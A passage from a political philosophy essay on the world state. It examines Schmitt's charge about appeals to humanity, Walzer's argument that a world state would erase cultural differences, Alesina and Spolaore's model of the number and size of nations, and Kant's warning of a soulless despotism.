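5. Humanity therefore cannot be a political unit, and it cannot wage war.
6. A state that says it is fighting for humanity is really one particular state using a universal word against another.
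7. By claiming the word for itself, it denies the word to its opponent, whom it can then treat as an outlaw from mankind. A war against such an opponent can become inhuman in the extreme.

Schmitt sums this up by adapting a line from the French anarchist Proudhon, "whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat". His example is Francis Bacon's remark that nature had outlawed certain peoples, such as the American Indians, because they ate human flesh. Schmitt notes that the Indians of North America were then exterminated. He adds that some day a people might be outlawed just for being unable to pay its debts, which German readers would have understood as a reference to the reparations their country owed for the First World War.

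The first five steps lead to the conclusion that a world state cannot exist, but this is partly a matter of definition. Schmitt allows that all people might one day live under a single organisation in which war and civil war were inconceivable. He denies only that it would be a state, since its members would be no more politically bound together than the tenants of an apartment block or the passengers on a bus. Anyone who wants such an organisation need not care whether Schmitt would call it a state. If civil war remained possible, a world government might have to fight rebels. Schmitt thinks every state must be ready to name enemies at home as well as abroad, so by his own test this government would still be acting politically.

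In *Does Collective Identity Presuppose an Other?*, Abizadeh (2005) argues against the assumption that a group needs outsiders to be a group. Two claims about individuals seem to support that assumption. Hegel held that I can see myself as a self only if another self and I recognise each other, and the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor holds that people develop a sense of who they are only in dialogue with others. Abizadeh replies that applying these claims to groups is a fallacy of composition, which assumes that what is true of each part is true of the whole. Each person may need other people to recognise and talk to, but they can find those people within humanity.

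Abizadeh also thinks that Schmitt treats two kinds of sovereignty as one: supreme authority over those inside a state and independence from those outside it. Existing states claim both, but a world state could have supreme authority with no outsiders to be independent from. This seems right, and it is enough to show that global solidarity is possible. Such solidarity may still be unlikely, since people often unite most readily against an outsider, and Abizadeh grants that a shared global identity may face many obstacles.

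### A loyalty held from inside

In *The Human Prejudice* (Williams, 2006), the English philosopher Bernard Williams explored a case that Schmitt's proviso about other planets leaves open. Benevolent aliens arrive who have been much more successful than we have at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural autonomy is destabilising, so they propose to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some people collaborate, while others organise under the banner "Defend humanity".

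Williams thinks that these resisters would be appealing to an ethical idea we already have, loyalty to one's own species. When we learn that there are human beings in a burning building, we send help for that reason alone, without asking how clever or self-aware they are. We rarely need to spell the idea out, because no other creature on earth can answer us by appealing to its own species. We have this loyalty because human beings matter to us as fellow humans. It does not depend on a belief that they matter to the universe, which Williams thinks has no point of view.

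Williams's account helps against Maistre as well as Schmitt. If he is right, people can care about humanity as members of it, much as they care about a nation, without needing an enemy. But his defence is awkward for a cosmopolitan. The aliens in his story behave much like a well-meaning world government, and Williams himself compares the humans who resist them to a people defending its identity against assimilation, such as the Basques. If "she's one of us" is a good reason when said of human beings, a Basque can ask why it is not also a good reason when said of Basques.

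*Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice"*, a set of course notes from the College of Charleston, points out that we still need to know which group loyalties are acceptable. Williams argues that racists, when challenged to defend themselves, had to make further claims, about intelligence for instance, and that these claims were false. "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without such support. That separates loyalty to humanity from racism, but it does not tell us what to do when humanity and a nation make competing demands. Williams was also wary of group loyalties in general, because coercive rhetoric, lies and violence often accompany them.

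### Who may speak for the group

The warning about misuse does not depend on Schmitt's theory of politics, and many historical cases support it. Leopold II of Belgium took control of the Congo in 1885 while promising to end the slave trade there and civilise the inhabitants. His agents then worked vast numbers of those inhabitants to death for ivory and rubber.

Leopold's critics used the same vocabulary against him. In 1890 the American historian George Washington Williams, who had travelled through the Congo, accused Leopold's government of "crimes against humanity". The accusation made sense because the Congolese were as human as the king. Schmitt's complaint that a state cheats when it treats its enemy as less than human likewise assumes that the enemy is human and that this should matter.

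Governments can abuse the name of the nation in the same way. In June 1794 the French revolutionary government passed a law against "enemies of the people" under which the only penalty was death, and most of those it killed were French. The Nazis called their victims subhuman while claiming to act for the German people, so a government can deny its enemies' humanity without claiming to speak for humanity. Arendt cites Hitler's motto that right is what is good for the German people, and fears that a majority of mankind might one day decide, by the same logic, that humanity would be better off without some of its parts. The mistake in both cases is to treat the good of a group as the measure of what is right, whatever the group's size.

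An impostor who claims to speak for a nation may be no easier to catch than one who claims to speak for humanity, because it can be unclear who belongs to the nation. Nationalist and democratic theories both justify power by appeal to the self-rule of those who live under it. In *On the Demos and its Kin*, Abizadeh (2012) argues that such theories cannot also settle who belongs to the self that rules. Someone has to decide who the people are before they can be asked anything, and a tyrant can decide this to his own advantage. He has less room to do so if he claims to speak for humanity, because its membership is not in question.

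Scholars still disagree about whether Schmitt's argument can be separated from his politics. He wrote the text before he joined the Nazi Party, but that does little to settle the question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sympathetic readers treat his work of the 1920s and early 1930s as separable from his Nazism, while others find continuity between his ideas of law and democracy and fascist ideology. In *The Challenge of Carl Schmitt*, Mouffe (1999) introduces essays by left-wing theorists who all think he deserves serious attention. On the right, the American investor Peter Thiel has also drawn on his ideas.

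Scholars disagree on whether Schmitt wanted to restrain war or unleash it. Burchard (2004), in *Puzzles and Solutions*, reports Robert Howse's view that Schmitt strips war of every moral limit so that the strong can rule the weak. Burchard gives more weight to the passages that warn against moral crusades. He thinks Schmitt valued the system of states because it lets people fight a public enemy without hating him or thinking him evil.

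Schmitt's warning about people who invoke humanity seems separable from the rest of his argument. Proudhon, an anarchist, had a version of it, and a pacifist could accept it. But in Schmitt's theory of politics, a people exists politically by naming its enemies, a state may have to name enemies among its own population, and no norm of justice can overrule the choice. Someone who believes all this has no ground for objecting when a government names its Jewish citizens as enemies, so the theory gave Schmitt no reason to refuse Nazism, though it may not have made him a Nazi.

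According to Suuronen, in *The Rise of the Homme Machine*, Schmitt came to believe after the war that people can respect one another's humanity only if they see it as something they share in God. Without that belief, he thought, an enemy merely stands for foreign values that one must destroy. So he accepted that a sense of common humanity, an idea he had earlier attacked, could restrain hatred, but only if religion sustained it.

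### Which humanity the charges hit

If "humanity" means all human beings, Maistre's charge fails, because the people now alive are as concrete as anything in politics. The charge about protection holds, because a population without common institutions cannot guarantee anyone's rights, but the same would be true of the French if they had no state.

Each person's worth as a human being belongs to that individual and doesn't depend on any collective agent. A stateless woman at a border already has this worth, even if humanity never forms a union. Arendt's evidence shows that officials can ignore her worth without consequences when no government defends her. That is a strong reason to build institutions that will defend her, but it doesn't show that her worth is imaginary. Rulers can also abuse talk of human worth, but if they treat their enemies as less than human, they contradict the principle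 they are appealing to.

The charges are strongest against the idea of humanity as a single agent. Nobody has shown that the human race meets List and Pettit's conditions, so Cloots was appealing to a sovereign that did not exist. Humanity could not guarantee the right to have rights either. Because it cannot speak as a body, it can never contradict a government that claims to speak for it, so Schmitt's warning applies especially here. Founders could make a world state an agent by giving it officials and procedures, but an act of its parliament would not be the will of the human race. If a world authority told the Makah that humanity had decided to spare the whales, they could fairly ask which people had decided this and by what vote.

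## How a world state could erase cultural differences

According to the homogeneity argument, a world state would make peoples more and more alike, even if none of its officials wanted this. The American political theorist Michael Walzer gives the fullest version of the argument in "Governing the Globe", an essay in his book *Arguing about War* (2004). He had already made most of it in a lecture, *International Society* (Walzer, 1999).

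Walzer compares seven ways of organising the world, from a single state with direct authority over every person to an anarchy of sovereign states with no common law. He judges them by how well they would promote peace, distributive justice, cultural pluralism and individual freedom. In theory, a global state would leave its citizens free to choose their own plans of life and make cultural difference a private matter. But Walzer finds it implausible that inherited differences would vanish while the state was forming. People would still belong to religions and historical cultures and want to express them in public. He expects the central authorities to ignore these groups, override their interests and repress their public life.

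This prediction does not depend on wicked rulers. Walzer thinks a global state would be much like existing states, only far larger, and that to last it would need its citizens' loyalty and its own political culture. In a revised text of the lecture, Walzer (2013) adds that it would have to look legitimate to everyone in the world. He does not see how it could do so while accommodating the present range of cultures and religions. In the 2004 version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says that "some cultures and most orthodox religions" need more separation than centralised global rule would permit. Kant had warned that a cosmopolitan constitution could lead to a "terrifying despotism", and Walzer thinks the danger is greater for groups than for individuals.

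The Old Colony Mennonites, a German-speaking Protestant community, stayed separate from the societies around them by moving. They left Russia for Canada in the 1870s, when Russia was ending their exemption from military service. In the 1920s thousands of them left Canada for Mexico, because Manitoba and Saskatchewan required schooling in English and Mexico let them run their own schools. If one school law had covered the whole world, they would have had nowhere to go. But large states sometimes let such groups live apart too. In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not make Amish children attend school beyond the eighth grade.

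Walzer himself gives the example of the Ottoman Empire, which ruled from a single centre but left cultures alone by allowing its religious communities, or millets, partial legal autonomy. He calls arrangements of this kind the most stable regime of toleration in history. But the rulers could always cancel the autonomy, and Walzer notes that individuals in such empires are often trapped in oppressive communities. Still, an emperor who wants taxes and quiet has little reason to make his subjects alike. A world democracy would have more reason, because its citizens would have to argue with one another, vote together and accept the result. Making a world state more democratic may therefore strengthen the argument that it would erase cultural differences.

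Walzer also argues that people best pursue peace, equality, freedom and cultural difference when many agents are trying. A failure in one place can then prompt action in another, and others can copy a success. He calls the dream of a single agent "a delusion", whether the agent is an enlightened despot, a communist party or a global state. The argument assumes only that the centre will sometimes be wrong, not that it will be repressive. Walzer's preferred world keeps its states but adds stronger global agencies, regional unions and associations that work across borders. He admits that nobody in it would be assigned to stop a massacre, and that help might come too late.

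His account is brief about how differences would actually disappear. There are at least four channels, and history provides some evidence about each.

### One law for conflicting practices

Suppose a woman complains to a world court that her people's customs let only sons inherit land. If the judges uphold her claim to equal treatment, their ruling ends the practice in every province that has it. A hundred such rulings may well all be right, but together they will leave fewer ways of organising a family. Walzer expects something similar even in a federation. Its members would share a code of rights, citizens who felt oppressed would appeal to the federal courts, and the member states would all become democracies in time. He says that as a democrat he ought to like this more than he does. He would prefer each people to reach democracy through its own politics, even though some may end up with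 another form of government, and he supports outside intervention when life and liberty are in danger.

Voters, like judges, can impose a common rule. In 1893, in the first popular initiative under their constitution, the Swiss banned slaughtering animals without stunning them first. Most French-speaking cantons voted against the ban but were bound by it too. It also stopped the country's Jews from slaughtering animals as their religious law required, and it is still in force.

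A common court can leave room for variation if it permits a practice in one place without requiring it elsewhere. The European Court of Human Rights did this when it upheld the Belgian slaughter decrees, since other countries remained free to allow halal and kosher slaughter. A single state can also have several bodies of law. India has separate family laws for Hindus, Muslims, Christians and Parsis, but this can leave some citizens with weaker rights than others. In 1985 the Indian Supreme Court upheld a maintenance payment to Shah Bano, a divorced Muslim woman. Many Muslims protested, and the following year Parliament passed a law restricting such claims.

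### Schools and official languages

At the time of the Revolution, most people in France did not speak French, which was one of more than 46 languages and dialects in the country. In 1794 the revolutionary priest Henri Grégoire estimated that only three million of the 29 million people in France could speak it. In *French* (2023), the economists Blanc and Kubo measured what happened once the state began to organise schooling on a large scale.

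An 1833 law, named after the minister François Guizot, required every municipality with more than 500 inhabitants to have a primary school for boys. Teachers had to teach in French and use state-approved textbooks. The ministry sent out a million copies of a reading primer, and the number of teacher-training colleges rose from three in 1828 to 72 in 1834. One of Guizot's advisers wrote that each school would be "a colony of French language in a conquered land". By 1863 only 92 of the country's 65,338 public primary schools taught in a local dialect. Teachers often hit pupils who spoke another language, or made them carry a token of shame.

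A village with 510 inhabitants in the 1830s was much like one with 490, except that the law applied to it. Blanc and Kubo therefore compared villages just above and just below the law's population threshold, using a survey of everyday speech from around 1900. For fifty common words, such as "dog" and "water", they counted the letters one would have to change, add or remove to turn the local form into the form used near Paris. They divided this count by the length of the longer word to get a distance between 0 and 1. In villages that had come under the law, the distance was lower by about 0.1, or roughly 20 per cent. About three-quarters of the effect came from vocabulary and the rest from pronunciation.

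These estimates depend on between 60 and 141 villages. The state also applied a rule against nepotism on local councils at the same cut-off, but that rule is very unlikely to have spread French. Blanc and Kubo also link the schooling to more participation in the French Resistance, less collaboration with the Nazis, and more votes against regional power in a 1969 referendum. Central schooling thus seems to have produced the loyalty that Walzer thinks a state needs, and some of its results were admirable.

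The best-known account of this change, *Peasants into Frenchmen* (Weber, 1976), dates it to between 1870 and 1914 and attributes much of it to local roads and railways. Baycroft (1995) tested the account on Flemish-speaking peasants in northern France and found it generally valid, but he separates loyalty from culture. French spread among the Flemish before 1860 and again after 1945. They were firmly loyal to the nation in between, several decades before they assimilated culturally. This is a problem for Walzer, because if people can be loyal to France while living as Flemings, a world state might win its citizens' loyalty without making them alike.

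A world state might try to make its peoples alike through schooling, as France did. In 1794 only about one in ten inhabitants of France could speak French. By common estimates 1.5 billion people, nearly one in five, speak English today, so a world ministry of education that chose English would start with a larger share of speakers. The most direct way to prevent this is to keep schools out of central control, as in Switzerland, where the cantons run them. Local resistance might also help. Blanc and Kubo find that schooling had a larger effect in France where more members of the elite were nearby, which suggests that Paris needed local allies.

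### Careers at the centre

A state can spread French in Brittany without punishing children for speaking Breton if all the good jobs are in French. The minimum salary for French schoolteachers had risen sixfold by 1880, when they earned more than many craftsmen. A farmer's son who mastered French could become a teacher and teach it to other farmers' sons. Blanc and Kubo conclude that the policy succeeded partly because people had begun to want education.

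A world state could erase cultural differences without officials forcing anyone to change. It would offer judgeships, ministry posts and research funds, and ambitious parents in every province would prepare their children to compete for them. Most of those who succeeded would settle near the capital and raise their own children in its language. Fewer people in the provinces would then write science or argue law in their local languages, which would give the next family more reason to switch.

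A people can resist a central government's choice of language, as Tamil speakers did in India. The constitution of 1950 made Hindi the official language of the union and allowed English to remain in official use for fifteen years. As the deadline arrived in 1965, students in Madras, where most people spoke Tamil, led protests in which dozens of people died. They feared, among other things, that examinations in Hindi would shut them out of the central civil service. In 1967 Parliament guaranteed that English would remain in official use. Tamil speakers can also make a career in their own state's government, working in Tamil. The compromise kept Hindi from becoming a requirement for the top jobs, but English now attracts people for similar reasons, and many Indian parents pay for schools that teach in it.

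### Movement without protected territory

States can now limit who settles on their land. Under a world government with a single citizenship, anyone could presumably live anywhere. If a valley of 40,000 people received 2,000 settlers a year, newcomers would make up half its population after twenty years, assuming births balanced deaths and nobody left. Shops and offices would start to use the newcomers' language, and soon after, the newcomers could outvote the old inhabitants on the school board.

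One remedy is to restrict entry. Indians from other parts of the country need a permit to visit Nagaland or Mizoram, two hill states with large tribal populations. This protects the residents but limits other citizens' freedom, and a similar rule in a world state would be hard to defend to a citizen who had nowhere decent to live.

The Swiss let people move around the country but make them adapt to the local language. When a family moves from Zurich to Geneva, its children attend public schools that teach in French, so they become French speakers and Geneva stays French-speaking. This approach protects very small language groups less well. Only about half of one per cent of Swiss residents have Romansh as their main language, and many villages that once spoke it now speak German. The canton of Graubünden treats a municipality as officially Romansh if at least 40 per cent of its people speak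 a Romansh dialect. This slows the change, but families can still stop speaking Romansh at home.

### Practices that harm members

A common law would end some practices that ought to end. Cultural diversity can be valuable in three ways, but could any of them justify keeping a practice that harms the people who live under it?

Margalit, Raz and Kymlicka argue that cultural diversity has value for the members of a culture when that culture gives them options and self-respect. Outsiders also benefit when they learn from what other cultures have tried. For example, inoculation against smallpox caught on in England after Lady Mary Wortley Montagu had seen it used in Constantinople in 1717. Value collectivists think the existence of different cultures is good in itself.

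If a religious community takes its girls out of school at the age of ten, it deprives some of its own members of the options that are supposed to make a culture valuable. The elders may reply that the community would collapse if girls stayed at school. This is sometimes true, though cultures often survive large reforms, as Quebec's did. Even when it is true, the elders are asking the girls to make a sacrifice that mostly benefits others. The culture's value to outsiders doesn't justify the practice either. Sociologists might learn something from the community, but a girl has no duty to give up her education for their research. The value of the culture in itself was too weak to justify making the last few families of a dying people carry on against their will, so it can hardly justify seriously harming a child.

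Adults who knowingly accept a harm are in a different position. A Makah whaler who goes out in a canoe risks his life for something he values, and that may be reason enough to let him. The Amish case is harder because the parents chose for their children. Justice William Douglas dissented in part from the 1972 ruling because he thought the court should have asked the children what they wanted.

Even when a practice has no good justification, it can be a mistake for a distant government to suppress it. Judges may misunderstand what they are banning, and people may hold on to a custom more tightly once outsiders attack it. Blanc and Kubo contrast France with several places where forced assimilation provoked a backlash. Walzer wants a minimal set of human rights enforced worldwide and most other disputes left to local politics. Whether that set should include girls' schooling is a good test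 of how small it can be.

### States, markets and small peoples

The strongest evidence for the homogeneity argument comes from France, a nation-state rather than a world government. There are roughly 7,000 living languages and fewer than 200 states, so most peoples already live under a government that belongs mainly to another people. Walzer regards sovereignty as a means of self-protection, which is why peoples without a state want one so badly. But he accepts that populations are too mixed to give every group its own state without great bloodshed. He also points out that American minorities often turn to the central government when local authorities mistreat them. Similarly, a Breton teacher in 1890 might have welcomed a world court that could overrule Paris.

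For peoples without a state, the argument gives little reason to prefer the present order. It is a stronger argument for having several governments. Occitan, the old language of southern France, is nearly extinct. Its closest relative is Catalan, which people speak mainly in Spain. Franco's dictatorship kept Catalan out of schools and public life for decades, but after his death Catalonia regained self-government and made it the main language of its schools, and millions of people speak it today. If a single government had ruled both regions with Guizot's policy, Catalan might well have declined as Occitan did.

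Nancy Kokaz, a political theorist, reverses the homogeneity argument in *Institutions for Global Justice* (2005). She thinks global capitalism is uprooting local communities, and that protecting them requires a global state strong enough to restrain it. That might work because a small country may hesitate to shut out a large retailer to save its village shops if it could lose the investment to its neighbour. A world government would not have to worry about companies moving abroad.

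Walzer concedes much of this. He writes that a global state would instantly turn multinational corporations into domestic ones, since they would have no borders to cross. But he adds that similar problems arise within states. The United States has long had one government over a continental market, and the same chain stores have spread across most of it. A global state would have the power to protect local communities from large companies, but it might choose not to, and it could use the same power against those communities.

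It is not entirely clear how necessary Kokaz thinks a world state is. In a 2012 essay for E-International Relations, Jan Dobrosielski says she holds that global justice does not strictly need one, but that one would be better than a society of separate peoples. He also reports Philip Pettit's objection that the world's cultures distrust one another too much to set up a world state. Existing states still have some ways to protect their cultures. Since the 1990s, for example, French law has required radio stations to play a minimum share of songs in French.

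### Reserving culture to the members

Many defenders of a world state would answer Walzer by limiting the state's powers. Wendt's version needs only to pool organised force, and a federal constitution could expressly leave schools, languages, family law and land to its members. Switzerland has worked in roughly this way since 1848. Its cantons keep every power that the constitution does not give to the federal government, and the country still has four national languages.

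Walzer doubts that a federation would protect everyone. He thinks only the groups that had achieved sovereignty before it formed would have a sure place in it, so there would have to be some procedure for recognising new ones. In India and Switzerland, groups have won recognition through years of campaigning, without needing an army. Telugu speakers in southern India got their own state in 1953, after a campaigner named Potti Sriramulu fasted to death for it, and in 1956 India redrew much of its internal map along linguistic lines. In Switzerland, French-speaking districts of the canton of Bern broke away to form the canton of Jura in 1979.

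The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö favours a world state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks sovereignty is indivisible, so the central authority must have the last word on which level of government handles a question. This is a problem for cultural autonomy because few laws are plainly about culture. Supporters of the Swiss ban on slaughter without stunning could describe it as a measure against cruelty, while to Jews it concerned religion. If the centre decides which description counts, the members keep their cultural powers only as long as the centre agrees.

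Something like this happened in Kashmir. Jammu and Kashmir joined India with special autonomy, including the right to stop outsiders from buying land. In 2019 the national government ended that autonomy, removed the restrictions on land and split the state into two territories under much closer control from Delhi. India's constitution lets Parliament redraw the states without their consent, a power that had earlier helped the Telugu speakers.

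The Swiss constitution is harder for the centre to override, because changing it takes a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. The federal government cannot cancel the cantons' powers on its own. This does not contradict Tännsjö, since somebody still makes the final decision, but the cantons take part in it. How much this protects a people depends on how many others vote with it. The French-speaking cantons were outvoted in 1893, and a people that controlled one member out of two hundred in a world federation would need many allies.

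## A formal model of scale against difference

A people that keeps losing votes in a large union may still gain from belonging to it, because the union spreads the cost of government over more taxpayers. In *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997), the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore built a mathematical model to weigh this saving against the disadvantage of living under laws that suit somebody else.

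The model represents the world's population as spread evenly along a line one unit long. A person's position on the line stands for both where she lives and what she wants from government, so the farther apart two people live, the more their preferences differ. Each state is a segment of the line with a single government. Its citizens choose the kind of government by majority vote, and the middle position wins because it beats any alternative.

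A government costs *k* to run, however many people it serves. A citizen gets *g*(1 − *al*) from it, as Dahm (2002) restates the model in the doctoral thesis *Coalitional Stability and Economic Efficiency*. A perfectly suitable government would be worth *g* to her, *l* is her distance from the government, and *a* measures how quickly its worth to her falls with distance. If *al* is greater than 1, she would be better off without the service. The economist David Friedman, who reviewed the pair's later book *The Size of Nations* for the Independent Institute, gives the example of a government that enforces religious conformity.

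Suppose there are *N* states of equal size. Each is 1/*N* long, so nobody lives further than 1/(2*N*) from her government, and the average distance is 1/(4*N*). If we count the world's population as one unit, people lose *ga*/(4*N*) in total because their governments don't suit them perfectly, and they pay *kN* for *N* governments. The total loss is

*ga*/(4*N*) + *kN*

Adding states reduces the loss from distance but raises the cost of government. The total is lowest when the two amounts are equal, so the best number of states is

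*N*\* = √(*ga*/4*k*)

or one of the whole numbers on either side of it. The table shows what happens when *ga* is 64.

| Number of states | Loss from distance | Total loss if *k* = 1 | Total loss if *k* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 17 | 32 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 40 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 68 |
| 8 | 2 | 10 | 130 |

When a government costs 1, four states are best, and a world state loses more than twice as much as they do. When a government costs 16, a world state is best, even though people disagree just as much. Spolaore (2012) points out in *The Economics of Political Borders* that one world government would always be the most efficient arrangement if savings from size were all that mattered.

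In practice, a world state would probably save little compared with a large country. A service with a fixed cost of $8 billion a year costs $1,000 per person in a country of eight million people, $8 in a country of one billion, and $1 in a world of eight billion. A small country could therefore get nearly all the saving by joining a large one. Spolaore reports that governments do spend a smaller share of national income in more populous countries. But Friedman notes that the figures in *The Size of Nations* show no statistically significant saving on defence, where one would expect it, and do show one on schooling, where one would expect it less because even a small country has many schools. Free trade further weakens the case for size, because a small country that can sell abroad has less need for a large home market.

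### A loss that comes with division

Alesina and Spolaore's 1997 model leaves out dangers that cross borders, such as war and pandemics. One way to include them is to add a loss *D*, not part of the original model, that people suffer whenever there is more than one state. In the example with *k* = 1, four states lose 8 + *D* and a world state loses 17, so the world state is best whenever *D* is greater than 9. This assumes that a world state would remove the danger completely. If it removed only half, because civil wars replaced some of the wars between states, *D* would have to be greater than 18.

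Alesina and Spolaore later modelled the danger of war in *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations* (2000). In their model, people from different countries sometimes come into conflict over resources, and each person's share depends on how much his country has spent on arms compared with the other's. When every country spends the same amount, the shares are what they would have been without any arms, so the world as a whole gains nothing from the spending. If there were only one country, it would spend nothing on arms, since the model assumes that compatriots never fight.

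Unlike *D*, this waste grows as the number of countries rises. By their formula, four equal states together spend 50% more on defence than two. If two states together spent 6 and four spent 9, the total losses in the example would be 17 for one state, 16 for two and 17 for four, so two states would be best. The risk of war can therefore be a reason to have fewer states without being a reason to have only one.

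### Why majorities may choose too many states

Alesina and Spolaore found that if people settle borders by majority vote, they generally end up with more states than is efficient. Dahm gives the number that survives such votes as the largest whole number below √(*ga*/2*k*). Before rounding, this is about 1.4 times the efficient number. In the example with *k* = 1, this means five states instead of four, which raises the total loss only slightly, from 8 to 8.2.

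Spolaore's 2012 essay explains why with an example of three equally populous regions, North, Centre and South. Suppose that government costs 9 per person if each region governs itself, but 3 per person in a union of all three. The union adopts the Centre's kind of government, and its laws suit Northerners and Southerners badly enough to be equivalent to a loss of 7 each. Staying would save them only 6 each in taxes, so these two-thirds of the voters choose to break up the union. Each of them gains 1, while each person in the Centre loses 6, which Northerners and Southerners have no reason to consider when they vote.

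The Centre could prevent the breakup by paying every Northerner and Southerner 2 to stay, which would leave people in all three regions better off than under independence. Spolaore thinks such payments are rare because it is hard to measure how much someone dislikes a government and because poor regions might have to pay rich ones. The centre can also stop paying once the others have joined and can no longer easily leave. A promise to a minority is more believable if someone outside the country can hold the government to it. In 1971 Italy signed a treaty with Austria that promised more autonomy to the German-speaking province of Bolzano and sent disputes to the International Court of Justice. A world state could not make a treaty like this, because there would be no other state to sign it.

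The finding about majorities depends on details of the model. Friedman objects that the model assumes losses rise in proportion to distance. If they rose much faster, a few people at the edges of a large state could suffer greatly without having the votes to leave, and majority voting would then produce too few states. This is closer to the situation of a small people in a world state, who might care intensely about their way of life but have a tiny share of the vote. Dahm instead changed the voting rule to require a two-thirds majority in every affected country before borders change. Under that rule, several different numbers of states can last, including the efficient one.

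In another version of the model, rulers who do not answer to voters choose borders to collect as much revenue as they can, and need to satisfy only some of their subjects to stay in power. If they need to satisfy fewer than half, they create states that are too large rather than too small. So if autocrats founded a world state by conquest or agreement, its existence would not be evidence that their subjects were better off in it.

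### Sharing out the tasks of government

In all these versions, each state has one government that sets one policy for everyone. In 1972 the American economist Wallace Oates asked which tasks should belong to central government and which to local governments. According to *The New Dynamics of Fiscal Federalism* (2025), his decentralisation theorem is that local provision of a public service is better than uniform central provision when people want different things and those who want the same thing live near one another. The theorem assumes that providing the service on a larger scale saves nothing and that what one place does has no effect on its neighbours.

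For example, if one province wants two hours of religious teaching a week in its schools and another wants ten, a common rule of six leaves each four hours from its preference. Separate local rules would give each province what it wants. But if a province upstream chooses how much waste to put into a river, the people downstream suffer the effects. *Optimal fiscal federalism* describes Oates's approach as a balance between the inefficiency of uniform central provision and the spillovers that local governments ignore.

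The theorem supports federation at least as much as it supports separate states. Suppose that in the example with *k* = 1, three-quarters of the cost of government goes to armed force and the rest to schools and family law, and that people disagree only about schools and family law. A single world force would cost 0.75. Eight local governments would cost 2 between them, and their citizens would lose another 2 from distance. The total loss would be 4.75, compared with 8 for four fully separate states. This assumes that people agree about when to use the world force, and that whoever controls it leaves schools and family law to the local governments.

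The economist Friedrich Hayek had already made a related argument in the fifteenth chapter of *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), which deals with international order. To plan an economy, he argued, people must agree on which aims matter most. Families usually can and small communities sometimes can, but as the planned area grows, people agree on less and planners must rely more on force. Hayek doubted that a Norwegian fisherman would give up the prospect of a better living to help a Portuguese fisherman. Planners for the whole world would have to impose a ranking of aims that many people did not share.

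Hayek was arguing against world planning, but he did want an authority above the state. It would enforce rules on what states may do, to stop them from harming their neighbours, but it would have no power to tell them how to use their own resources. In the model's terms, planning increases the loss from distance because it makes people share decisions they could have taken separately. A world authority that only kept the peace would cause much less of this loss.

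In Federalist No. 10, written in 1787 to defend the proposed American constitution, James Madison argued that disagreement can protect minorities, because a majority is harder to form and less able to impose its will in a larger and more varied republic. Alesina and Spolaore's model cannot show this effect, because the median voter always gets her way. Madison's argument is a good reply to the fear that one large group would oppress the rest of a world state. But it doesn't help someone who wants to plan the world's economy, because the same disagreement may prevent a world parliament from forming the majority needed to run it.

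### A single line and a single total

Real disagreements have more than one dimension. The Makah are close to the Native people of Chukotka, across an ocean, on whaling, but closer to their American neighbours in the language most of them speak. A border that suited them on whaling might not suit them on language. Economists still use a single line because it makes the mathematics manageable. Li and Zhang (2026), in *A Linear Model of Geopolitics*, also place the world on a line, although distance in their model affects the cost of trade and does not represent differences in preferences. They explain that a border on a line is just a point, whereas borders on a map have irregular shapes that make general results very hard to derive.

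The basic model also treats people's preferences as fixed, but governments can change them, as France did with its schools. Suppose a world state in the example with *k* = 1 taught everyone much the same language and customs, until *ga* had fallen from 64 to 4. Its total loss would fall from 17 to 2, and the best number of states would be one. By this measure, the world state would have succeeded by erasing differences, which is what the homogeneity argument condemns. Spolaore recognises that preferences change, noting, for instance, that religion once mattered more than language in drawing the borders of the Low Countries and now matters less.

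Even if preferences stayed fixed, one could object to adding up everyone's losses. Spolaore (2022), in *The Economic Approach to Political Borders*, mentions an alternative inspired by Rawls: choosing the borders that are best for the worst-off. In the example with *k* = 1, the worst-off are the people at the borders, who each lose 12 with four states, about 11.3 with six, and 33 under a world state, so six states are better than four by this standard. A moral cosmopolitan could accept either standard, since both count every person equally.

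Adding up losses also requires measuring taxes and ways of life in a common unit. Spolaore defends this by arguing that most people will accept somewhat less autonomy for a higher income, or the reverse. That seems true of many choices, but it does not follow that many small savings can justify destroying what a few people value most. If a merger imposed a loss of 10 units on each of 1,000 people and saved a million others 0.02 units each, it would pass the test, because the savings would total 20,000 units and the losses 10,000.

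The total also includes only losses to persons. If a world state and a group of four states had the same total, a value collectivist could still prefer the four states because more peoples would survive under them.

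## The danger of a government with no outside

In Alesina and Spolaore's basic model, governments always do what the median voter wants, so the worst that can happen to anyone is to live under laws that suit somebody else. A government that no longer answers to its voters can do much more harm. According to the tyranny argument, a world state might become such a government, and nobody would be outside it to offer its subjects help or refuge.

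### Kant's soulless despotism

The classic version of the argument is in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (Kant, 2010), an essay by the German philosopher Immanuel Kant first published in 1795. Kant held that states with no common law above them are in a condition of war even when nobody is fighting, because each is the judge in its own case. Every ruler would like to end this condition by ruling the world himself, but Kant thought this would be worse than leaving the states separate.

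Kant argued that laws "progressively lose their vigor" as a government spreads over more territory. The result is a "soulless despotism" that destroys "the seed of good" and finally breaks down into anarchy, leaving the world with neither freedom nor peace. He thought that nature uses differences in language and religion to keep peoples from merging. These differences cause hatred and provide pretexts for war, but as civilisation advances, peoples come to agree more about principles. They can then reach a peace that rests on lively competition, whereas a despot gets peace by draining everyone's energy.

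Weak laws can lead to despotism in Kant's sense, which is government where the same ruler makes the laws and carries them out, so that his private will replaces the public one. A provincial governor can rule this way if no general law reaches him, and so can an emperor who sends soldiers because nobody obeys his judges. Kant doesn't explain why despotism then gives way to anarchy. Perhaps he thought that people whom despotism had made passive would be unable to govern themselves once the central government failed.

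The claim about size is less convincing now than it was in 1795, when an order from Madrid took months to reach Peru. India's government now rules more people than were alive in the world then, and where its laws are weak, distance is rarely the reason.

### Conquest or size

The same essay also defends a world state. Kant writes that reason requires states to leave their lawless condition as individuals do, by giving up their wild freedom and accepting binding public laws. They should form a state of peoples that would eventually include everyone on earth. He calls this "the positive idea of a world republic". Because states do not want it, he recommends a "negative surrogate", a voluntary league that tries to prevent wars but cannot coerce its members. Most readers have concluded that Kant gave up on the world state, and John Rawls cited him in ruling one out.

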